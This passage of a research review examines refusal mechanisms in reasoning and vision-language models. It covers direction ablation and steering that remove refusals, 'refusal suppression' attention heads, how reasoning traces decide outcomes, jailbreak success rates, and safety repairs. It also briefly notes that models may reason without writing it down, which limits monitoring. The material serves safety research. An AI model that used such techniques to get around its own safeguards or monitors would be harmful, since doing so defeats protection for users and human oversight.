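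Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction at every layer of each trained model. In all three families, the directions from plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from safety reasoning. In Llama and Qwen models trained with the first two methods, the direction's length relative to the size of the activations peaked in the later middle layers and then declined. In those trained with safety reasoning, it grew gradually through the network. Gemma didn't show this gradual growth clearly.

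Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety reasoning installs a distinct pathway, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. After plain fine-tuning, activations at the end of the prompt already reflect whether the reply will open with a refusal. After safety reasoning, Gemma and Qwen open with a trace whether or not they go on to refuse. If Nguyen and colleagues measured the direction at the end of the prompt, as most studies do, it would look different because the decision comes later, even if the final refusal used the same mechanism. This explanation works less well for Llama, which often refused direct requests without a visible trace.

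The search for components is inconclusive. After safety reasoning, the most influential component in all three models was a late-layer MLP, but it promoted refusal in Llama and opposed it in Gemma and Qwen. MLPs were also the most influential components in Qwen after the other two methods. Qwen is an awkward test, though, because it was already a reasoning model, and the team switched its thinking mode on for safety reasoning and off for the other two methods.

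Steering also gave mixed results. Steering the safety-reasoning version of Gemma along its own refusal direction cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%, but the same kind of steering in Qwen cut it only from 32.4% to 30.8%. A more informative experiment would have ablated, in the safety-reasoning model, the refusal direction taken from the plainly fine-tuned model. If that stopped the safety-reasoning model's refusals, the two models would share a last stage despite the low similarity of their directions.

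### Old representations with new connections

Research on backtracking, a behaviour other than refusal, shows how reasoning training can reuse a base model's representations and also add something new. In backtracking, a reasoning model writes "Wait" and tries another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran both Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled reasoning version on the reasoning model's traces. They computed a direction in each model from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

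Adding the original model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding either model's direction to the original model did not. The original model's direction also didn't directly raise the probability of "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that only the reasoning model connects to backtracking. Ward and colleagues warn that this is only part of the mechanism, since the direction is often active when the model doesn't backtrack. Still, training apparently led this one model to use an existing representation in a new way, whereas in s1.1 the existing representation of harm remained but lost some of its influence.

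In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) modelled how activations move from sentence to sentence in four pairs of original and reasoning models. The reasoning models had more clearly structured transitions between internal states. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that training may amplify structure already present in the original models, but they tested only reasoning problems, so their results don't show what happens to refusal.

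Refusal changes a great deal when a model is first trained as a chat assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after such training. The direction for true and false statements barely changed, and the base model's version steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own. But the two models' refusal directions had very low similarity. Ablating the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction left them at 95%.

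The base model's direction may not represent refusal. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect harm recognition. Another result from Du and colleagues supports this. They added the base direction to an intermediate version of the model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, and that version refused 85% of harmless requests. A direction that represents harm could cause these refusals by making harmless requests seem harmful. In the finished chat model, though, adding the direction produced refusals only 8% of the time.

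### Reuse or a new pathway?

The two conclusions about reasoning training mostly concern different questions. Yong and Bach started with chat models that already refused reliably, as did Zhu and colleagues. Mathematics training contains no refusals, so it is unlikely to create a second refusal mechanism, and any refusals that remain probably come from the first. Nguyen and colleagues started with what they describe as base models, which answered at least a third of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Each method therefore had to create or greatly strengthen refusal. The study compared the results of these methods with one another, but didn't test whether safety reasoning replaces a refusal mechanism that already works.

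Yong and Bach's repaired model comes closest to such a test, because it began as a safe chat model and learned some safety reasoning along with mathematics. Its compliance score, measured along the original model's direction, dropped below that of s1.1. In about 37% of its safe responses, the trace still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. Training the model to refuse through reasoning therefore still moved it back along the original direction. Fifty examples may have been too few to create a separate refusal mechanism. More training in safety reasoning could add a second mechanism, and some refusals would then survive ablation of the original direction.

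## Where refusal is decided in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model can decide to refuse before, during or after its trace, which makes it harder to tell whether it still refuses along the original direction. The model may write several hundred words before its answer, and it can use all of them when it generates the answer. If the model writes in its trace that the request is harmful and that it should decline, it can recompute the refusal signal from that text even after a researcher has erased the signal at the prompt.

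### Does the trace affect the outcome?

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. They added 500 borderline prompts for this test, because GPT-OSS-20B refused most of the others. Each of their four models wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers per trace. A judge model, which saw the answer but not the trace, gave each answer a score from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. (The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models under test, but its scores were close to those of GPT-4o mini on a sample of 200 answers.)

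They then compared two standard deviations for each prompt, one over all 25 answers and one over the five answers that followed a single trace. Suppose a model writes two traces for a request, and every answer scores 0 after the first trace and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. If the trace made no difference, the answers after each trace would mix 0s and 1s, and the two standard deviations would be similar.

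| Model | Average score | Standard deviation over all answers | Standard deviation within a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would happen anyway, because a set of five answers usually varies less than a set of 25. If a model gave one harmful answer in 25 by chance, the standard deviation would be 0.20 over all the answers but would average 0.08 within traces, since four of the five traces would show no variation. Chance can therefore reduce the standard deviation by a factor of up to about 2.5, which is more than the fall in the first three models. The fall in GPT-OSS, by a factor of 15, is too large to explain this way.

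Individual prompts are better evidence. In both the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS, at least 32 prompts got a mix of refusals and compliant answers overall, but answers that followed the same trace almost all agreed. If each answer were a coin flip, all five of a prompt's traces would have unanimous answers for only about one prompt in a million. For these prompts, the text of the trace determines whether the model refuses.

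The test is less informative for the other prompts. If all 25 answers are refusals, the model may have decided before it started the trace, or it may have reasoned its way to the same conclusion five times.

### The first sentence or the whole trace

To find where in a trace the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of the split prompts for each of these two models and resampled the traces. They kept the first sentence of a trace, let the model write the rest ten times, and scored the ten answers. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Once the ten answers agree, the rest of the trace has little effect on the outcome.

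In the distilled Llama model, the answers came to agree early in the trace, often after one sentence. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request, 15 continuations of one opening had an average score of 0.98, and 15 continuations of another averaged 0.00. The team reports scores for 28 openings across six requests, and 20 of the openings averaged at most 0.15 or at least 0.85. The other eight averaged in between, leaving the outcome more open.

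The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose average fell on the same side of 0.5 for 23 of the 28. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this gave them the same associations between openings and outcomes. They didn't try the openings on DeepSeek-R1 or on a model with a different teacher, so the similarity might instead arise because any model continues in the direction that its first sentence sets.

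In GPT-OSS, the outcome settled gradually over the trace. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply to a request. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to a judge model that takes safety into account. A distilled model only learns to imitate its teacher's traces, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that it may produce what looks like deliberation without actually deliberating.

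The difference in training could plausibly explain why GPT-OSS decides more slowly, but the two models also differ in size and were given different prompts. The examples given for the Llama model are plainly harmful requests, while those for GPT-OSS are borderline, including one for a social media post against surrogacy. Borderline requests require more deliberation from any model, so the slower decision could come from the prompts as much as from the training.

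### Is the outcome already settled at the start?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) later found much less deliberation, even in GPT-OSS. Its probes were trained to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse, using the activation at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the probes ranked a refused request above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A control based only on the first word the model wrote did little or no better than chance. Within the prompt, the signal was weak until the last few positions and then rose sharply, which is consistent with the model deciding there.

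Ri and colleagues also resampled traces. They cut each trace after its first 20%, 40% and so on, sampled eight answers from each shortened trace, and computed

variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. If four of the eight are refusals, the variation is 1. If seven are, it is 0.44, and if all eight are, it is 0. Coin flips would average 0.875. With only the first 20% of the trace, the models averaged less than 0.2.

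Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between sentences that leaned towards refusing and sentences that leaned towards answering. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch, and found that 71% to 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the answers. About three quarters of them came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

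These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues based their sentence-by-sentence results on prompts chosen because the trace decided the outcome. Such prompts are a small minority for GPT-OSS, whose answers to a typical prompt barely vary. The results can both hold if a model decides whether to refuse most requests before it starts reasoning and decides the rest during the trace.

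The probe result is also consistent with the trace influencing whether the model refuses. An activation at the first token may encode how harmful the request looks, which would predict the outcome well even if the model only used that information later. Ri and colleagues scored harmful and harmless prompts separately, so the probe can't have relied only on the difference between the two groups. But some harmful requests are more blatant than others, and the probe's predictions could still reflect that difference.

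*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of a medical model, found that harm recognition and refusal appeared at different times. Verbalised readings of the model's internal state showed concern while it was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse. They showed the same concern for the six harmful requests it answered. Signs of refusal clearly separated the two groups only once the model was generating its output. With only 20 harmful requests, the study can't overturn the probe results from Ri and colleagues, but it suggests that an early safety signal may reflect recognition of harm rather than a decision to refuse.

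Letting the models reason changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more of both, and GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing it down, so findings about written traces may not carry over to newer models.

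### Removing a refusal direction from a reasoning model

If the trace itself can lead a model to refuse, ablating a direction in the activations might work less well than it does in chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested ablation with two directions per model, one from the marker tokens at the end of the prompt and one averaged over all the tokens of the trace. They computed both by contrasting prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. All of these prompts were harmful or borderline, so the directions are less likely to represent harm alone than directions computed from the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

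They ablated each direction at every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues did. The first two results columns give the average score on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, where 1 means every answer was fully harmful. The last two give refusal rates on a test set of 487 prompts.

| Model | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Score, trace direction | Refusals, end-of-prompt direction | Refusals, trace direction |
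|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 38.7% → 10.1% | 38.7% → 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 29.8% → 4.1% | 29.8% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60.0% → 8.5% | 60.0% → 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 93.4% → 7.0% | 93.4% → 3.5% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. The first two columns support this, but the last two look much like the results for chat models. The 24 prompts are probably among the hardest to get a model to answer. The larger test also appears to count a prompt as refused only if its average score is below 0.4, so a model that still refuses a prompt half the time may no longer count as refusing it.

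Some of the apparent resistance in GPT-OSS comes from the model breaking down, which isn't evidence of a second refusal mechanism. After ablation of its end-of-prompt direction, 40% of its traces on the 24 prompts looped or turned into gibberish and never finished, and the team scored these as 0. Nearly all the traces that did finish led to harmful answers. Qwen3-8B is a better candidate for a second mechanism, since almost all its traces finished and its average score was still only 0.60.

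In the distilled Llama model, ablating the trace direction removed most refusals on the 24 prompts, while ablating the end-of-prompt direction removed far fewer. This is consistent with refusal often being decided in the first sentence of the trace. But in the other three models, ablating the end-of-prompt direction removed slightly more refusals than ablating the trace direction. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity in all four models.

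Ablating the trace direction also reduced scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. In chat models, the same procedure hardly affected general ability. One possible reason is that a model reasons differently when planning an answer than when explaining a refusal. A direction averaged over whole traces would include that difference too, and removing it could damage ordinary reasoning.

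The team fitted these directions in the reasoning models, so the results show that refusal still depends on directions in the residual stream, but not that these are the same directions as in the original chat models.

### Steering with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the trace from that of the activations. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it had refused. They computed a refusal direction at the end of the instruction, using refused harmful requests and harmless ones, and subtracted it at one layer to push the model towards answering.

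With the original trace held fixed, steering got the model to answer up to 39% of the requests, depending on the layer. Steering with a direction taken from the end of the trace had a similar effect, with 43% answered. With no trace, steering got the model to answer 70%. When the model was steered while both rewriting its trace and answering, it answered 94%. It answered 48% when given the rewritten trace without steering.

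Four of these results form a neat comparison:

| Trace in the context | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0% | 39% |
| Trace written under steering | 48% | 94% |

Rewriting the trace adds 48 percentage points without steering and 55 with it. Steering the answer adds 39 points with the original trace and 46 with the rewritten one. Both effects are large, but neither alone accounts for all of the 94%.

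Yang and colleagues conclude that the trace and the activations jointly encode refusal. But a single final stage that takes input from both could produce the same results. Suppose the model refuses when its position on the refusal axis is above 2, and a request with its original trace sits at 4. Steering alone subtracts 1.2, leaving 2.8, and rewriting the trace alone subtracts 1.4, leaving 2.6, so the model still refuses in both cases. Doing both leaves 1.4, and the model answers. In this example, the trace is another input to the refusal stage, much like an image or a translated request.

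The 70% answer rate without a trace suggests that the original trace counteracted the steering. Even if steering shifts the activations at one layer, the earlier layers still process a trace that supports refusal, and they can pass that signal on at every position. But the comparison lacks a control, because the study doesn't report how often the unsteered model answers without a trace. That rate could be above 0, since the model normally reasons before answering.

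With 100 requests, each percentage is uncertain by up to about ten points either way. Sampling error could explain the gap between 39% and 43%, but not the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94%. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results may also inflate all the steering figures. The team's scoring classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 answers.

A result from one model shows little more than that this is possible in a distilled model. This model often commits itself in its opening sentence, so letting it rewrite the trace may matter more than it would in other models. Yang and colleagues also haven't established which parts of the trace affect the answer. In the traces they inspected, the originals contained ethical reasons and the steered ones didn't, but they didn't check whether this held across all the samples or whether removing those sentences would change the answers.

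### A fall at the end of the trace

If the trace argues for refusal and the model still answers, something must change at the step from trace to answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for this change by training a probe on last-layer activations at the very end of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse. They then applied the probe at every token and called the predicted probability of refusal the refusal score.

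In reasoning models with weak safety, the score on harmful requests rose during the trace, stayed high, and then dropped abruptly at the few fixed tokens that close every trace. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking model, which are safer, showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. They also found that cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. This pattern fits the three models in Ri and colleagues' study for which reasoning led to more answers.

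### Does the probe read refusal or harm?

Every positive example in the probe's training data was a harmful request that the model refused, and every negative example was a harmless request that it answered. A probe that detected harm rather than refusal would therefore have scored just as well.

Yin and colleagues trained the probe at the end of the trace, and there it probably detects refusal. It gives low scores to harmful requests that the model is about to answer, whereas a pure harm detector would give them high ones. Activations in the middle of the trace differ from those the probe was trained on, so a sentence there about how dangerous the request is could easily raise the score, whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

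The results from Ri and colleagues make this more likely. They measured how far apart refused and answered traces were at each point, relative to the variation within each group. The separation was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace, and recovered at the end. If refused and answered traces look alike in the middle, a high score there is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. It may instead reflect something both kinds contain, such as talk of harm. The two studies used mostly different models, so this is only suggestive.

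On this reading, the model recognises the harm throughout the trace but never forms a firm intention to refuse, so there is no such intention to suppress at the end. The probe would only start to measure its intended target at the closing tokens.

That leaves an apparent conflict with Yong and Bach, who found that perceived harm falls after sentences in which the model excuses its own compliance. If the probe measures harm, its score should also fall during the trace. One reason it might not is that Yong and Bach measured the change at particular sentences, and many harmful answers come from traces with no such excuse. They also studied a different model, s1.1-7B.

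Another possible reason is the shape of the probe's output. The probe adds up evidence into a number z and converts it to a probability:

refusal score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z fell steadily from 6 to 3 over the trace, the score would only fall from 0.998 to 0.953, which would look flat on a plot. If z then fell to −3, the score would drop to 0.047. A gradual loss of perceived harm could therefore look like a plateau followed by a cliff. Plotting z would show whether this happens.

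### The attention heads behind the fall

The tokens that close a trace are always the same, so any difference between requests at those tokens must come through attention. Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the closing tokens and recorded whether each head raised or lowered z. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly, and the team calls these refusal suppression heads.

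With all heads intact, about a third of JailbreakBench attacks succeeded against the two distilled DeepSeek models. Removing up to 3% of the heads (roughly 30 of the 1,000 or so in the distilled Llama model) brought the attack success rate below 10%. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but that result is close to circular, because the team had selected heads that lowered the score.

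The fall in attack success is the best evidence that these heads matter, and it isn't circular. A comparison with removing random heads would strengthen it. The team warns that removing many heads can break the output, and a safety classifier may well count broken text as harmless. It's also unclear whether the heads suppress anything. They might carry the plan for an answer from the trace to the closing tokens, in which case removing them would stop the model from using that plan.

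### Repair with 700 examples

Yin and colleagues used the fall to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the score at the end of the trace from the high score before it. They then fine-tuned the two distilled DeepSeek models on the 700 examples with the largest falls, about 1.7% of the data. The table gives attack success rates (Llama model first, Qwen model second) and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

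| Training data | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| All examples | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| 5,616 chosen by a judge model | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest falls | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

Training on the 700 examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set and reduced accuracy less. This fits the idea that these models already recognise harm and need only a stronger link to refusal. The study didn't test 700 random examples, so it doesn't establish that the size of the fall is a good way to choose them. Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples, chosen without any internal signal, although they mixed them into the original reasoning training. The study also took its training examples from WildJailbreak, so its results on that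 benchmark may overstate how well the repair generalises.

Yin and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal, which can be severe after this kind of training. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the STAR-1 safety traces, attack success fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same data had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS, where attack success rose from 26.5% to 71.7% and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. Training on traces from another source may have disrupted the way GPT-OSS had already learned to reason about safety rules.

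## Whether a repair made in one place works in another

Yin and colleagues trained and tested their repair in text. Researchers can learn more about shared mechanisms by making a repair in one setting and testing it in another. For example, they could train a model on text and test it with harmful images, or check whether a model that refuses reliably still does so after reasoning training.

The two-dimensional example shows how such a repair could only partly work. Suppose training on text lowers the boundary for refusal from 2 to 1.4. The model now refuses a harmful photograph at 1.5, although the training included no photographs. But it still answers a harmful photograph at 1, whose harm it did not detect, and it now refuses a harmless request at 1.6. A useful test therefore needs pictures whose harm is hard for the model to detect, and harmless requests that sound harmful.

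### Unlearning harmful answers in text

The boldest claim that developers can fix safety once dates from 2024. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing something it has learned to produce. They trained only the backbones of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, used no images, and minimised:

loss = −0.5 × (error on harmful answers) + (error on refusals) + (change in output on ordinary prompts)

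The minus sign means that training rewards the model for failing to reproduce harmful answers, which makes them less likely. The second term trains it to refuse instead, and the third preserves its other behaviour.

The team compared this with training on images. The image dataset FigStep consists of pictures of typed harmful requests, and JailBreakV combines jailbreaks written for language models with several kinds of image attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced an unsafe answer. The Jailbreak in Pieces attacks put the harmful content in the picture.

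| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.5, JailBreakV | LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.6, JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 28.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV images | 7.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images to the training takes about six times as long and brings no benefit. The claim of no benefit is too strong, because FigStep is small and contains only one kind of picture, while the text dataset covers many kinds of harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV images did nearly as well as unlearning on text. The team itself says the range of harms in the data matters more than the modality.

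After the training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at 68%, so the model had not started refusing everything with a picture. But the quality score of its answers to TruthfulQA fell from 0.49 to 0.31, although the training had used questions from the same dataset to preserve ordinary behaviour. In LLaVA-1.6 the score fell only from 1.25 to 1.20. Neither test includes harmless requests chosen to sound harmful, where over-refusal usually appears.

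Text-only unlearning could protect against image attacks without making the model any better at recognising harmful images, because it acts on the answer, which is text whatever the input was. Chakraborty and colleagues observed that an unlearned model often began a harmful answer and then turned away from it, so it may have been reacting to its own words. This is good evidence that text and image inputs share a last stage, but weak evidence that harmful images reach that stage by themselves.

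The 2024 result also comes from two early models. Steering with MARS raised refusals in newer models too, but they still failed to refuse many unsafe images.

### Getting images to activate the text model's safety layers

Another approach repairs the route to the refusal mechanism and leaves the mechanism itself unchanged. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, froze every weight in three vision-language models and trained a small addition to the input. One version adds a fixed pattern to every image. The other inserts 100 to 300 artificial token vectors, which don't correspond to any words, between the image and the question.

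Of the 1,000 training examples, 400 paired a harmful picture and harmless wording with a refusal. Another 400 paired a harmless picture and nearly the same wording with the model's original answer. For example, "How can you make someone into this in reality?" came with a picture of an injury, while "How can you train someone to pilot this in reality?" came with an aeroplane. The remaining 200 were ordinary questions.

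| Model | Harmful images refused | With image pattern | With token vectors | Harmless requests refused (original, pattern, vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 24.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 0.3%, 7.8%, 0.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 0.5%, 5.8%, 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 0%, 6.3%, 1.5% |

The harmful training pictures covered only gore, pornography, guns and insulting gestures, but refusals also rose for political, racial and privacy harms. With the token vectors, Llama's refusal rate for privacy violations rose from 34.8% to 92.7%. A few hundred pictures could hardly have taught the model what a privacy violation is, so the repair probably relied on knowledge already in the backbone. The token vectors reduced general ability only slightly. Llama's MM-Vet score fell from 51.3 to 50.7 with the token vectors and to 47.4 with the image pattern.

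The matched harmless examples were essential to the repair. Models trained without them learned to refuse a style of question. They refused more than 90% of harmless pictures that came with similar wording, and they refused fewer harmful pictures of unfamiliar kinds. Testing only harmful pictures from familiar categories could have made training without the matched examples look successful.

The team compared activations layer by layer to see where the repair acts in Llama. With text, activations for harmful and harmless requests began to diverge around layer 9 and differed most near layer 20. With images, there was no clear gap in those layers. Each version of the repair changed the activations of harmful image prompts more than those of harmless ones, and this difference grew over roughly the same layers.

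This overlap suggests that the repair activates the text mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than the team claims, because two mechanisms could easily occupy the same middle layers. The training also required a large change for harmful prompts and a small one for harmless prompts, so some difference between them had to appear somewhere. Ablating the text refusal direction with the repair in place would be a better test.

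The size of the gains fits the same explanation, since they were largest in Llama, which the team considers the safest of the three models in text, and smallest in LLaVA-1.5. But three models are too few to establish this, and they also differ in their vision components. The repair's training also depended on harmful pictures, so the repair is not text-only.

### Separate corrections from text and image tokens

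If one correction were enough for both modalities, adding a second should make little difference. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, derived one correction from text tokens and another from image tokens. Their method, CARE, looks for directions u in the MLP outputs of the middle layers along which harmful prompts vary much more than harmless ones:

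λ = (variance on harmful prompts along u) / (variance on harmless prompts along u)

A direction with a variance of 8 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones has λ = 4. For each kind of token, CARE removes the 256 directions with the largest λ and adds back part of a typical harmless activation. It then averages the two corrected versions, giving more weight to the one that changed the activation more.

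The table gives attack success rates against Qwen2.5-VL. In the last two columns, the images contain adversarial noise optimised either to make the model produce toxic text or to get past its refusal.

| Correction | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | Noise for toxic text | Noise for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 20.0% | 61.1% | 73.2% |
| Random directions | 36.1% | 22.3% | 64.4% | 73.1% |
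| From text tokens | 26.7% | 10.7% | 46.1% | 30.2% |
| From image tokens | 17.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 8.7% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 10.7% |

On MM-SafetyBench, the text correction lowered attack success by 9.6 points and the image correction by 18.8. Together they lowered it by 27.6, close to the sum of 28.4. If both corrections had removed the same thing, the second would have added much less. The text correction did better on JailBreakV, where more of the harm is in the wording, and did little against noise designed to produce toxic text.

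This is some of the best evidence that a text repair can leave a large image problem behind, but it doesn't show that refusal has two mechanisms. The attacks may shift activations in different ways before they reach a shared last stage, in which case each shift needs its own correction. Fu and colleagues also measured harmful answers, not refusals, and a model that has lost some of the detail it needs to answer will give fewer harmful answers. The prompts used to find the directions from text tokens also included attack images, so a correction fitted without images might do worse.

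CARE lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score by 5.7%. In supplementary tests, Fu and colleagues found that refusals rose from 15.1% to 21.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Refusals rose by at most 2.5 points on three ordinary benchmarks, so testing only on ordinary questions would have missed most of the increase.

### Carrying a safety direction to image generators

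A repair might also carry over to a different model altogether. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took a direction from a language model and used it to steer models that generate images and video. They started with 1,000 pairs of prompts that differed in one unsafe detail, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. The average difference between the safe and unsafe activations gave a direction v. They then fitted a map T from the language model's activations to those of the generator, using 27,000 harmless texts, and added the mapped direction:

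h′ = h + αT(v)

Here α sets the strength, and the team rescaled T(v) to suit the size of the generator's activations. Fitting the map only on harmless text avoids the bias towards refusal that Bosco and Srinivasan found in maps fitted partly on harmful prompts.

The table shows the percentage of 4,703 risky prompts that led to an unsafe image, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. The first map is a rotation and the second is a linear regression.

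| Image generator | Unsteered | Random direction | Generator's own direction | Llama direction, rotation | Llama direction, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 28.1 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 29.9 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 22.2 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 17.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 10.5 |

The regression column is the most convincing because its results are so close to those the team got with a direction fitted on unsafe prompts in the generator itself. The rotation gave lower rates but sometimes did more damage. A measure of how far the images differ from real reference images (lower is better) rose from 31.7 to 73.5 in Z-Image-Turbo, but only from 29.2 to 34.4 in Flux1-Schnell. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, random directions also reduced unsafe images and made images match their captions less well, so part of the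 effect in those two models may come from general disruption, a problem the Flux results don't have.

In the video generator Wan2.2, unsafe output fell from about 75% when the model was steered in the unsafe direction to 7%, so the improvement over the normal model is smaller than these figures suggest.

Although the generators produce images, Poppi and colleagues mostly showed transfer from one text model to another, because they steered the text encoder that reads the prompt. All the harmful content was in the prompts, and the generators drew a safer scene instead of refusing. The study is therefore evidence that text models share a representation of harmful content. It doesn't show whether a harmful photograph triggers a text model's refusal. With this method, developers can reuse safety work without collecting unsafe prompts for every new generator.

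### What reasoning training does to vision-language models

Vision-language reasoning models start from a text model and get further training on images and on reasoning, either of which could weaken the text model's safety. In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five of these models with the four models they came from. A judge model rated outputs for harm from 0 to 5, and ratings of 4 or 5 counted as successful attacks. The average success rate was 28.2% for the original models and 59.5% for the reasoning models, counting the reasoning trace as well as the answer. For answers alone, the reasoning models' rate was still 25.89 percentage points higher than the original models' rate.

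These averages seem to describe plain harmful requests in text, because the original models' average harm rating was only 1.43, while one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 3.6 on MM-SafetyBench's image jailbreaks. Reasoning training thus weakened refusal even without an image. In R1-Onevision, which is based on Qwen2.5-VL, the average rating for plain requests about illegal activity rose from 0.04 to 3.03, and the rating for jailbreak versions of these requests rose from 2.48 to 4.31. A shared mechanism would explain why text and image safety fell together, but one round of fine-tuning could also damage two separate mechanisms.

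One model, Mulberry-Llama, seemed to become safer, but only on plain requests, where attack success was 4.8 points lower than in the original. Fang and colleagues suggest that it could be a blueprint for safe reasoning models, but under MM-SafetyBench's image jailbreaks, its average harm rating over ten categories rose from 2.5 to 3.4.

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, also found Mulberry-Llama less safe than its original model on all three of their jailbreak benchmarks. They studied 11 reasoning models and used two further benchmarks to test whether a model detects undisguised hazards. For the seven models whose original is known, attack success rose by an average of 11.53 points.

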